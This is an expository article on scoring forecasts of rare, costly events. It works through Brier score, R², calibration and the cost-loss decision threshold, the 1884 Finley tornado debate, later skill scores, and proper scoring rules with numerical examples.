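# Matching forecast scores to decisions when rare outcomes matter most

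## What a forecast score measures and how a trivial forecast can win

A forecast is a statement about an outcome that nobody knows yet, such as whether the roads will freeze tonight, whether a patient will relapse, or how many people a war will kill next month. A forecast score is a number that measures how closely the forecast matched what happened, and a forecaster's rating is their average score over many cases. Weather services, hospitals, banks and AI developers use these averages to choose between forecasting systems, and often to train them.

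A forecasting system with a smaller average error can still lead people to costlier decisions. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished a forecast's quality, which is how well it matches the observations, from its value, which is the benefit to people who use it. Murphy also wrote that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" (quoted in Palmer and Richardson, *Decisions, decisions…!*, 2014). Quality and value differ most for events that are both rare and expensive. A forecaster who says "no tornado" every day is right almost every day but helps nobody. Meteorologists argued over this case in the 1880s, and the same problem has since arisen in medicine, finance, the study of armed conflict and tests of AI models.

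### Squared error, R² and calibration

The most familiar score is the squared error, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Overshooting and undershooting by the same amount count the same, and an error twice as large counts four times as much. For a yes-or-no event, the forecast is a probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of a 30% chance of frost has a squared error of 0.49 if frost comes and 0.09 if it does not. The average squared error over many such forecasts is called the Brier score, and lower scores are better. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) explains that the Brier score is mathematically the same as the mean squared error.

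A squared error means little by itself, because its size depends on the units and on how much the outcome varies. R² puts it on a common scale by comparing the forecaster with someone who gives the average outcome every time:

R² = 1 − (forecaster's summed squared error) ÷ (summed squared error of always forecasting the mean)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, and a forecaster no better than the mean gets 0. For a yes-or-no event, the mean is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs. A trivial forecast is one that uses no information about the case at hand, such as always giving the base rate or always saying the event won't happen.

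Many readers will know R² as the share of variance that a model explains, a number between 0 and 1. It stays in that range when the model is fitted and judged on the same data. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023) argue in *The out-of-sample R²* that on new data, R² is best understood as a comparison between the model's forecast and the mean. If the mean forecasts better, R² is negative, with no lower limit. Negative values are normal in some fields. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) tested a set of standard predictors of stock returns one at a time, and all but the dividend-price ratio had a negative R² against the historical mean.

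R² also depends on which mean serves as the benchmark. The blog post *R-squared as Forecast Evaluation Metric* holds back the last twelve months of a well-known series of monthly airline passenger numbers as the test. The benchmark is the mean of those twelve months, which no forecaster could have known in advance. Forecasting the mean of the earlier years gives an R² of −8.24 against this benchmark, and repeating the figure from the same month a year before gives 0.54.

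Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), the plan for a competition in forecasting deaths in armed conflict, gives an example: if a well-calibrated model puts a 30% probability on at least 100 deaths in each of ten cases, three of the ten should see that many. A user can take a calibrated forecast at face value, which is how Gneiting and Resin (2021) put it in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*. But calibration is cheap. The base rate, given every time, is perfectly calibrated and does nothing to tell one case from another. Gneiting and Resin therefore split an average score into three parts:

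score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of a forecast that always gives the mean outcome, and discrimination is the gain from separating likely cases from unlikely ones. With squared error as the score, R² equals discrimination minus miscalibration, divided by uncertainty. A forecaster can therefore separate the cases rather well and still have a negative R², if miscalibration exceeds discrimination.

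### The protect-or-not decision

The value of a forecast depends on the decision it is used to make. The simplest model of such a decision dates to the early twentieth century, and David Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes it for weather forecasts. A user faces a possible event, such as ice on a road. Protection costs C whether or not ice forms. Without protection, the user loses L if ice forms and nothing otherwise.

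Suppose the probability of the event is p. Protecting costs C for certain. Not protecting costs L with probability p, so pL on average. Protecting is cheaper when C is less than pL, that is, when

p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the decision threshold. A user with C = 2 and L = 100 should act on any probability above 2%, although many people instinctively wait until an event is more likely than not. Richardson acknowledges that the derivation is limited by its assumptions that the consequences can be expressed as numbers and that the user cares only about the average expense over many occasions.

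Real thresholds tend to be low. Richardson collects estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.03 for raisin growers and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, takes 0.1 as typical for users of weather warnings. The model is still in use. *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applies it to rate a system's forecasts of extreme rain up to six hours ahead.

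A user without a forecast can either always protect, which costs C per case, or never protect, which costs the base rate times L per case on average. Never protecting costs less when the base rate is below C/L.

### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are events, a base rate of 1%. Protection costs 2 and an unprotected event costs 100. Forecaster B gives a probability of 0.5 in 40 cases, 8 of which are events, and a probability of 0 in the other 960, 2 of which are events.

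Each of the 40 flagged cases adds 0.25 to B's squared error whether or not the event happens, for a subtotal of 10. The two missed events add 1 each, bringing B's total to 12. A forecaster who always says "never" misses ten events at 1 each, for a total of 10. A forecaster who says 1% every time has a total of 10 × 0.99² + 990 × 0.01², or 9.9. B's R² is therefore 1 − 12/9.9, or about −0.21.

A user who follows B protects 40 times, because B's forecast of 0.5 is far above the 2% threshold. Protection costs 80 and the two missed events cost 200, for a total of 280. A user who follows "never" loses 1,000, as does one who follows the base rate, because 1% is below the threshold and that user never acts. Protecting every time costs 2,000. *Skill Scores*, from the training site EUMeTrain, teaches that when a forecast scores worse than the standard forecast, one might as well use the standard one.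 Here that advice would raise the user's total cost from 280 to 1,000.

B scores worse than "never" only because of the 40 flagged cases, since the two forecasts are identical for the other 960. The event happens in 20% of those 40 cases, so B's forecast of 0.5 is off by 0.3 and "never" is off by only 0.2. Hoessly gives a single-case example. If the true chance is 10%, a forecast of 0 has an expected Brier score of 0.1 and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125, though anyone with a threshold of 2% would be far better off with the 25% forecast. B would have beaten both trivial forecasts on squared error with any figure between roughly 0.01 and 0.39 in the flagged cases.

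Richardson recommends replacing each miscalibrated probability with the frequency of the event in the cases where that probability was forecast, so B's 0.5 becomes 0.2 and B's 0 becomes 2/960, about 0.002. (In practice those frequencies would have to come from earlier cases, and the correction would be less exact.) The squared error falls to about 8.4 and R² rises to about 0.15. The user's decisions stay the same, because 0.2 is still above the 2% threshold and 0.002 is still below it.

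| Forecast or strategy | Summed squared error | R² | Times protected | Events unprotected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" | 10 | −0.01 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Base rate (1%) every time | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| B as first stated | 12 | −0.21 | 40 | 2 | 280 |
| B recalibrated | 8.4 | 0.15 | 40 | 2 | 280 |
| Always protect | – | – | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

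Gneiting and Resin's decomposition splits B's original score of 12 into 9.9 of uncertainty, minus 1.5 of discrimination, plus 3.6 of miscalibration. The repair removes the miscalibration and leaves the discrimination, which was all this user needed, unchanged. A correlation would have detected that discrimination even before the repair, since the squared correlation between B's forecasts and the outcomes is 0.15 both before and after. R² and the squared correlation are equal on the data used to fit a regression, but *Designing for Prediction* (2026) shows that they differ on new data.

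The trivial forecast won only because B was miscalibrated. A forecaster whose probabilities match the frequencies in the sample never does worse than the base rate on squared error. (The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.) Even after recalibration, the R² of 0.15 looks small, although it corresponds to a 72% cut in cost.

### Why a small R² can go with a large saving

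A result in *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) explains the mismatch. For a calibrated forecast, R² equals the share of events caught minus the share of non-events flagged, averaged with equal weight over every decision threshold from 0 to 1. At any threshold between 0.002 and 0.2, a user of the repaired B catches 8 of the 10 events and protects needlessly in 32 of the 990 other cases. The difference is about 0.77, which is very good. Above 0.2 the user never protects and below 0.002 the user always does, so the difference is 0 in both ranges. The range from 0.002 to 0.2 covers only 0.198 of the scale, so R² is 0.198 × 0.77, or about 0.15. Most of that average comes from thresholds that a user with C/L = 0.02 will never apply.

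Something similar happens with real forecasts. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which had a base rate of 2%. The forecasts' skill score, which is R² computed from the Brier score, was only 0.06. Yet the users whose costs suited the forecasts best saved around 60% of what perfect forecasts would have saved them.

Miscalibration can still do harm. Suppose a second user faces the same loss of 100 but pays 30 for protection, so the threshold is 30%. If this user takes B's original 0.5 at face value, they protect 40 times for 1,200 and lose another 200 on the missed events, for a total of 1,400. Ignoring B would have cost 1,000. After the repair, B's 0.5 becomes 0.2, so the user never protects and the total is 1,000. The same 3.6 of miscalibration that cost the first user nothing therefore cost the second user 400.

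R² on new data fairly compares a forecast with the mean forecast on squared error, but it leaves out C and L, so it does not distinguish errors that change a decision from errors that do not. Weigel, Detman and colleagues (2006) made a similar criticism in *Decision theory and the analysis of rare event space weather forecasts*, which deals with disturbances that can damage satellites and power grids. They observed that modellers usually tune a forecast to squared error or correlation, while the user's gain depends on hits and false alarms. For the first user in the example, each of B's 8 hits saves 98 (the loss avoided, less the cost of protection) and each of the 32 false alarms wastes 2. The net saving is 784 − 64 = 720, which is the whole difference between 1,000 and 280.

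### Medical tests and conflict deaths

The example is invented, but Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) worked out a close medical parallel in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. In their scenario, 20% of patients have a condition that is deadly if missed and easy to treat. A sensitive test catches 95% of the sick and wrongly flags half of the healthy. If a positive result counts as a forecast of 1 and a negative result as 0, the test has a Brier score of 0.41. Assuming that nobody is sick scores 0.20, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. With a treatment threshold of 5%, for instance C = 5 and L = 100, following the test costs 3,950 per 1,000 patients, compared with 5,000 for treating everybody and 20,000 for treating nobody.

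Recalibration puts the test ahead of "nobody is sick", as it did for B. When each result is replaced by the actual share of patients with that result who are sick, the test's score drops to 0.139. Assel and colleagues also included a second test, which catches only half of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. After recalibration it scores 0.117, better than the sensitive test, but at the 5% threshold it costs more, at 10,700. This problem is more serious than B's because recalibration doesn't fix it. Calibration keeps an informative forecast from scoring worse than the base rate, but it does not ensure that the better-scoring of two informative forecasts costs less to follow.

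When outcomes are numerical, trivial forecasts can be hard to outscore, even with elaborate models. The VIEWS competition included a benchmark that predicts zero deaths everywhere, which is useless to a relief agency choosing where to go. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* describes this benchmark as hard to beat on a map of small grid cells. On the competition's main score, where lower is again better, the zero forecast averaged 0.45 over 2018 to 2023, against 0.51 for a benchmark built from each cell's previous twelve months and 2.15 for one that carries the last observed value forward.

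*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes one of the entries, which covers 13,110 cells in Africa and the Middle East, fewer than 0.4% of which record any deaths in an average month. For 2018, its main model had a mean squared error of 62.4, and the all-zero forecast had 65.8, only about 5% worse. On mean absolute error, which does not square the errors, the all-zero forecast beat all three versions of the model, with 0.144 against 0.149 for the best version. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median is zero in a cell where deaths are unlikely in any given month.

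## 1884 to 1893: tornado forecasts and the first measures for rare events

John Park Finley was a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the country's weather service. According to NOAA's *Finley's Rules*, the Corps put him in charge of tornado investigations in 1882 to find ways to forecast tornadoes. He looked for patterns on the weather map, such as a well-defined area of low pressure with heat and moisture flowing north into its southeast quadrant.

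In March 1884 Finley began issuing forecasts twice a day for 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the procedure. Finley used the 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. maps to judge whether conditions in each district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. A "favourable" forecast counted as correct only if at least one funnel cloud passed clearly inside the district during that period. More than 800 stations sent in reports, but Finley conceded that they did not cover the whole territory, so some apparent false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

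Pooled over March, April and May, the results were:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley measured accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were correct, which was (28 + 2,680) ÷ 2,803, or 96.6%. In August a correspondent who signed as "G." wrote to *Science* that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. In September the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert showed that forecasting "no tornado" all 2,803 times would give 2,752 correct forecasts, or 98.2%.

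To be more accurate than someone who never forecasts a tornado, a forecaster needs more than half of their tornado forecasts to come true. Only 28% of Finley's did. Gilbert wrote that never forecasting a tornado would have been more accurate in every period Finley had published. The pooled counts contain one exception, the eight-hour forecasts for May. Finley forecast tornadoes ten times in that set and was right eight times. His accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for never forecasting one.

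### The replies of Gilbert, Peirce and Doolittle

Gilbert was not hostile. In the opening paragraphs, which Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints, Gilbert praised Finley's progress and objected only to treating forecasts of a rare event and of a common one as equally difficult. Gilbert's first remedy was to leave out the correct negatives:

hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses) = 28 ÷ 123 = 0.228

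On this and the measures that follow, higher is better. Gilbert saw that the ratio would come out higher for common events than for rare ones even if the forecaster's skill were the same, because some hits are luck. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 cases would expect 100 × 51 ÷ 2,803 hits, or about 1.8. Gilbert's second ratio subtracts these lucky hits from the top and the bottom:

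(28 − 1.8) ÷ (123 − 1.8) = 0.216

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce replied in November, with a different idea of chance. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, sets out the derivation. Imagine that an infallible witness makes a share i of the forecasts. An ignorant witness makes the rest, and says "tornado" a fraction j of the time whatever the weather. The hit rate is the share of tornadoes that the two witnesses forecast. The false-alarm rate is the share of tornado-free cases in which they forecast one. Then

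hit rate = i + (1 − i)j

false-alarm rate = (1 − i)j

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves i. For Finley,

i = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Finley's results look as if the infallible witness had made 52% of his forecasts and the ignorant one had made the rest, saying "tornado" in about 5% of them. A forecaster who always says "tornado", never says it, or says it at random has an expected score of 0.

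Myrick Doolittle, a mathematician, multiplied Peirce's difference by the difference between how often tornadoes followed tornado forecasts and how often they followed "no tornado" forecasts. Tornadoes followed 28 of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts and 23 of his 2,703 "no tornado" forecasts, a difference of 0.280 − 0.009, or 0.271. Multiplying this by Peirce's 0.523 gives 0.142. Doolittle also reached this figure using Gilbert's estimate of lucky hits, and concluded that about 92% of Finley's success with tornado forecasts was skill. Murphy shows that the measure equals the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes. Because the correlation is squared, a forecaster who was always wrong would also get a perfect score of 1.

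### How many false alarms equal one miss

Each measure implicitly weights a miss relative to a false alarm. One can find this weight by changing one of Finley's misses to a hit and calculating how much the measure improves, then restoring the table, changing one false alarm to a correct negative, and comparing the two gains.

| Measure | Finley | "Never" | False alarms equal to one miss | Implied decision threshold |
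|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.982 | 1 | 50% |
| Gilbert, first ratio | 0.228 | 0 | 4.4 | 19% |
| Gilbert, second ratio | 0.216 | 0 | 4.2 | 19% |
| Doolittle | 0.142 | undefined | 5.9 | 14% |
| Peirce | 0.523 | 0 | 54 | 1.8% |

The last column converts the weight each score gives a miss, relative to a false alarm, into a threshold for the protect-or-not decision. A false alarm wastes C, and a miss forgoes a saving of L − C. If one miss is as bad as w false alarms, then L − C = wC, and the decision threshold C/L is 1/(1 + w). For accuracy, w = 1, so it suits a user who should act only when a tornado is more likely than not. Peirce's score suits a user whose threshold equals the base rate, here 51/2,803 or 1.8%.

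Peirce also wrote down a formula for the money a forecast makes. If p is the saving from a correctly forecast tornado and l is the loss from a false alarm, then

average profit per forecast = (p × hits − l × false alarms) ÷ all forecasts

Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts. For Finley's forecasts, the profit per forecast is (28p − 72l) ÷ 2,803, which is positive whenever p is more than about 2.6 times l. With C = 2 and L = 100, the costs in the earlier example, p is 98 and l is 2. The total profit is then 2,600, or 0.93 per forecast, while "never" earns nothing. Finley's forecasts were less accurate than "never", but they would have saved this user many times the cost of protection, though they would not have paid off for a user whose protection was expensive.

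Ranking forecasts by Peirce's profit measure is guaranteed to give the same order as ranking them by his other measure, hit rate minus false-alarm rate, only when p/l equals 2,752/51, or about 54.

### Later replies and later names

The discussion continued for nearly a decade, partly over what should count as a hit. In 1887 George Curtis applied Gilbert's first ratio to the tornado forecasts for June 1885 and got 0.21. When he also counted adjacent districts, the ratio rose to 0.40. He concluded that fixed districts were the wrong unit and that the forecaster should place a movable area on the map each day.

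In 1890 Nichols wrote that whether a warning is wise depends on "not simply the likelihood of the event but its relative importance". A probability too low to justify an ordinary forecast might therefore justify a tornado warning, which is the C/L rule in words. Nichols also saw that a forecast should be judged against what people would have gained or lost without it, relying on experience and the look of the sky.

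In 1893, Wladimir Köppen doubted that any single number could express a forecast's worth and preferred to show what followed each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts. A user can compare these percentages, but not the scores 0.523 and 0.142, directly with C/L.

Later researchers reinvented most of the measures. Gilbert's first ratio reappeared as the threat score in 1949 and as the critical success index in 1975. Peirce's score is called the true skill statistic in meteorology and Youden's J in medicine. In 1888 Doolittle corrected Finley's accuracy for chance, got 0.355, and dismissed the result as having no scientific value. Forecasters now call this chance-corrected measure the Heidke skill score, after Heidke, who published it in 1926.

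Two measures popular in machine learning also belong to this family. F1 is twice the number of hits divided by the sum of events and alarms, which for Finley is 56/151, or 0.37. It always ranks forecasts in the same order as Gilbert's first ratio. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, so its square is Doolittle's measure.

### Ebert and Milne's argument for Peirce's score

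With so many measures in use, Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, tried to settle which one is right for rare and severe events. They set three requirements:

- The measure should correct for hits that a forecaster could get by chance.
- It should judge the forecasts against the events, and not the events against the forecasts.
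- It should charge more for a miss than for a false alarm.

They argue that Peirce's score is the only one in the literature that meets all three.

The requirement about chance rules out accuracy, F1 and Gilbert's first ratio. Random forecasts have no fixed score on these measures, so the same score can be better than chance in one setting and worse in another. The requirement seems right, and Gilbert had already accepted it in 1884.

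Ebert and Milne argue that the number of tornadoes should stay fixed when we ask how much better forecasters could have done. They explain this with an image from Doolittle. Peirce had imagined an all-knowing prophet whose forecasts match the weather, while Doolittle's additional factor corresponds to an all-powerful djinn who makes the weather match the forecasts. Ebert and Milne say forecasters are in the prophet's position, so it would be a poor excuse to say that more tornadoes would have raised their score. They reject both Doolittle's measure and F1 on these grounds, because both include the share of alarms that come true.

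That rule is reasonable for rating a forecaster's skill, but someone who has just received a tornado warning needs to know how often such warnings come true, and the rule excludes that figure. Ebert and Milne say they are concerned with quality and not value, as Murphy distinguishes them, so this does not refute them, but it does limit what a user can learn from their preferred score.

Ebert and Milne's requirement about errors is harder to defend as stated. They compare two forecasts of 500 cases, each with 5 hits and 489 correct negatives. Forecast A has 1 miss and 5 false alarms, and forecast B has 5 misses and 1 false alarm. Peirce's score is 0.823 for A and 0.498 for B, while the Heidke score is 0.619 for both. They take the equal Heidke scores as evidence that the Heidke score fails to penalize misses more than false alarms. However, there are 6 events in A's cases and 10 in B's, so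 the two are not forecasts of the same events. When the events stay fixed, as Ebert and Milne's own rule about direction requires, the Heidke score does penalize misses more. On Finley's table, one miss lowers the score as much as 4.2 false alarms. In a related passage, they acknowledge that the Heidke score gives forecasters the right incentive.

The two scores therefore differ mainly in how many false alarms they count as equal to one miss, which is 54 for Peirce's score and about 4 for the other. The right number depends on C and L, which cannot be worked out from the base rate. Suppose a rival to Finley catches 38 of the 51 tornadoes but raises 472 false alarms. Peirce's score is higher for the rival, at 0.574 against 0.523. A user with C = 2 and L = 100 would also do better with the rival, gaining 2,780 from its forecasts and 2,600 from Finley's. A user with C = 10 and L = 100 has a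 threshold of 0.1, which Stephenson regards as typical for weather warnings. This user would gain 1,800 with Finley but lose 1,300 with the rival, and would do better to ignore the rival's forecasts.

False alarms lower Peirce's score so little because the false-alarm rate divides them by the very large number of tornado-free cases. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, an Australian teaching page, notes that for rare events the score approaches the hit rate. Doubling Finley's false alarms to 144 would lower it only from 0.523 to 0.497. Ebert and Milne acknowledge that their chosen score encourages more alarms than the Heidke score does, which they consider an advantage when events are severe. They also acknowledge that this weighting is a disadvantage when events are severe but common.

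Their example from avalanche forecasting shows how much the choice of score matters. The method, which Heierli and colleagues tested in 2004, finds the past days most similar to today and forecasts an avalanche if at least k of them had one. A lower k gives more alarms. For the Swiss data, where the base rate was 7%, Peirce's score is highest at k = 2 and the Heidke score at k = 3. For the Scottish data, where the base rate was 20%, Peirce's score is highest at k = 3 and the Heidke score at k = 5. Never forecasting an avalanche would give the highest accuracy for the Swiss data, because fewer than a third of the alarms came true at any k.

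Ebert and Milne recommend the values that maximize Peirce's score. Using those values means counting one miss as equal to about 13 false alarms in Switzerland and about 4 in Scotland, only because avalanche days were more common in the Scottish data. If misses and false alarms had the same consequences in both places, a road manager would have no reason to weigh them differently.

### What happens as events become rarer

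Under Peirce's score, one miss lowers the score as much as 9 false alarms when the base rate is 10%, 99 when it is 1%, and nearly a million when it is one in a million. Nikolopoulos (2025) argues in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* that a measure for very rare events should weight misses this way.

The argument concerns models that give each case a number between 0 and 1. A user picks a cutoff and raises an alarm whenever the model's number is above it. Nikolopoulos asks which cutoff gives the best value on each measure, and what happens to that cutoff as the base rate falls. Many measures can be written, at least approximately, as

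A × hit rate − B × false-alarm rate + a constant

The best cutoff is the number that is B/A times as common among events as among non-events. For Peirce's score, B/A is always 1, so the cutoff does not change with the base rate. For accuracy, A is the base rate and B is one minus the base rate, so B/A is 99 at a base rate of 1% and grows without limit as events become rarer. The cutoff then rises towards 1, where no alarm is ever given. Nikolopoulos argues that the Matthews correlation also moves the cutoff towards 1, and that F1 moves it to 0 or 1 depending on the model.

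The simulations drew the model's outputs from one fixed distribution for events and another for non-events, and lowered the base rate from 1% to one in a million. Each combination of model and base rate had 2,000 runs. With a moderately good model, the best cutoff for F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.99 as events became rarer. The range for the Matthews correlation was almost the same. With a much better model, both cutoffs ranged from 0.43 to 0.84.

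Nikolopoulos also reports that the best cutoff for balanced accuracy drifts from 0.24 to 0.60 with the moderate model. Balanced accuracy is Peirce's score rescaled, so its exact best cutoff is the same at every base rate, about 0.39 for this model. The drift must come from the small number of simulated events, between 20 and 100 per run.

The proposed replacement is a family of measures:

hit rate ÷ (α × false-alarm rate + 1 − α)

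The user sets α between 0 and 1, and a higher α penalizes false alarms more heavily. The base rate does not appear in the formula. In the simulations, the average best cutoff stayed between 0.29 and 0.48, depending on α and the model.

Nikolopoulos then tried the measures on a public set of consumer loans. The test sample had 45,000 borrowers, 6.64% of whom fell seriously behind on payments within two years. To imitate rarer defaults, Nikolopoulos removed defaulters until only 42 remained among 42,056 borrowers, a base rate of 0.1%, and left the model's probabilities unchanged. Across the samples, the best cutoff ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 for F1 and from 0.07 to 0.71 for the Matthews correlation. The new measures gave average cutoffs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 for the three values of α. These cutoffs varied less in absolute terms, but relative to their size they varied about as much as the F1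 cutoffs or more.

### Whether a steady cutoff is desirable

For a user with fixed costs and calibrated probabilities, the decision threshold is C/L at any base rate. The cutoff on the model's raw number depends on the base rate, because the same number means a lower probability when events are rarer. For a user with C = 2 and L = 100, the threshold is 2%. In the moderate simulated model, a 2% chance of an event corresponds to a raw number of 0.43 at a base rate of 1% and 0.86 at a base rate of one in a million. This user's raw cutoff should therefore rise as events become rarer, and the rise is not a sign of a faulty measure.

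Choosing the cutoff by Peirce's score would keep it at 0.39, which means acting once the event's probability reaches the base rate. With a base rate of one in a million, the model would raise about 79,000 false alarms per million cases for a 90% chance of catching the one event expected among them. Protecting after every alarm would cost the user about 158,000 per million cases, while doing nothing would cost 100 on average.

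Nikolopoulos anticipates the objection and answers it by assuming that the loss from a miss is roughly inversely proportional to the base rate, so an event that is ten times rarer must be about ten times worse. This may hold when rarer events are also larger, as with floods. It doesn't fit the loan experiment, where deleting some defaulters from the sample made defaults rarer but didn't change the loss from each remaining one.

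The loan results can be checked against the costs of errors. In one scenario, Nikolopoulos supposes that a missed default costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, and the new measure puts the cutoff at about 1%. With calibrated probabilities, the cutoff that minimizes expected cost is 1/(1 + 20), or 4.8%. In the sample with a base rate of 0.1%, the model's probabilities were far too high because it had learned from data with many more defaults. After correcting for this, a stated probability of 0.71 means a true chance of about 3%, and the lowest-cost cutoff for a lender with the same 20-to-1 costs is a stated probability of about 0.78. Nikolopoulos calls F1 cutoffs above 0.70 implausible for credit screening, but for this lender they happen to be roughly right.

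A different problem with F1 is that the warning threshold that maximizes it can differ between forecasters, even when they serve the same user with the same costs. If the probabilities are calibrated, one more alarm for an event with probability q adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, on average, 2q to the numerator. In a large sample, this raises F1 only when q is more than half the current F1, so the best threshold is half of the highest F1 the forecaster can reach. To maximize F1, a forecaster whose best F1 is 0.8 should warn at 40%, and one whose best F1 is 0.2 should warn at 10%.

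## 1950 to 1989: probability scores and the decision problems they represent

A forecaster who only issues warnings has to choose the probability at which to warn, and the best choice depends on the scoring rule. If forecasters state the probability instead, they can leave that choice to each user. The score should then give forecasters an incentive to state the probability they believe.

Brier (1950), working at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a new score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* because existing scoring systems led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". It was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. For each possible outcome, Brier's score squares the difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not), then adds up the squares. With two possible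 outcomes, such as rain and no rain, both contribute the same error, so the original score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern Brier score.

Brier tried his score on ten actual forecasts, with rain on three occasions. On the original scale, the forecasts scored 0.19. Stating a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, the best possible result for a constant forecast, but a forecaster would have had to know in advance that it would rain three times. Stating 20% every time, as someone might have done based on past climate records, would have scored 0.44. Brier wrote that forecasters who stated only 0% and 100% without the skill to justify it would be "fooling nobody but" themselves.

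### Why the Brier and logarithmic scores are proper

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. With probability q the event happens and the squared error is (1 − p)². Otherwise the squared error is p². The score the forecaster should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q, so forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. A score with this property is called proper. The Brier score is strictly proper because stating any other probability gives a worse expected score.

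The logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Its expected value is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and the slope of this expression as p changes is (p − q) ÷ [p(1 − p)]. The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the lowest point is again at p = q.

The squared error and the logarithmic score treat very small probabilities differently. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the squared error is 0.980, and after a forecast of 0.1% it is only slightly worse, at 0.998. The corresponding logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who states 0% for an event that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic score, and their average stays infinite however good their later forecasts are.

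Absolute error looks like a natural alternative, but it is not proper. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

which is a straight line in p. Whenever q is below one half, the line slopes upwards and the lowest point is at p = 0. A forecaster who believes that the chance of a tornado is 10% expects an absolute error of 0.18 for saying so and 0.10 for saying 0%. For rare events, absolute error thus gives forecasters a reason to say "never" even when they know better.

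Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules*, credits John McCarthy with working out in 1956 the general form of all smooth proper scores for a yes-or-no event. There are infinitely many such scores, and all of them give the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability, but they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, note that researchers have written much about which scores are proper but very little about which proper score to choose. In practice, people mostly use one of a few familiar scores.

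### Murphy's split of the Brier score

Allan Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) separates the Brier score into three terms. To compute them, one groups the cases by stated probability. Suppose group k contains a share w of all cases, the forecaster stated P for each of them, and the event happened in a fraction f of them. If b is the base rate over all cases, then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

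reliability = sum over groups of w(f − P)²

resolution = sum over groups of w(f − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Reliability is what Gneiting and Resin call miscalibration, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution is what they call discrimination. Brier's article gives an early example of poor reliability. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained only half the time when the forecasters put the chance at 80% or more.

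Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shortens Murphy's long derivation by using three Brier scores: one for the forecasts as issued, one for the forecasts after replacing each P with its f, and one for forecasting the base rate every time. Reliability is the issued score minus the recalibrated score, resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, and uncertainty is the base-rate score. The recalibrated score cancels in reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, leaving the issued score. The same subtraction works for any score, and Bröcker showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score splits in this way.

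The split needs enough cases in each group. If a forecaster never states the same probability twice, each group has one case and every f is 0 or 1. Even a forecaster who picks probabilities at random then gets the highest possible resolution. Grouping nearby probabilities helps, but the three terms may then no longer add up exactly to the original score, as Siegert explains.

Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. It is 0.25 at a base rate of 50%, 0.0099 at 1% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. Someone who knows only the base rate of a 1% event scores 0.0099. A calibrated forecaster who removes nine tenths of the uncertainty about a 50% event has done remarkably well but gets a worse score, 0.025. If two forecasters answered different sets of questions, their Brier scores may differ mainly because one set had rarer events.

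Resolution can never exceed uncertainty, so rare events also have little effect on a score averaged over a mixed set of questions. Forecasting a 1% event perfectly improves the score by 0.0099 per case. Removing about 4% of the uncertainty about a 50% event improves it just as much.

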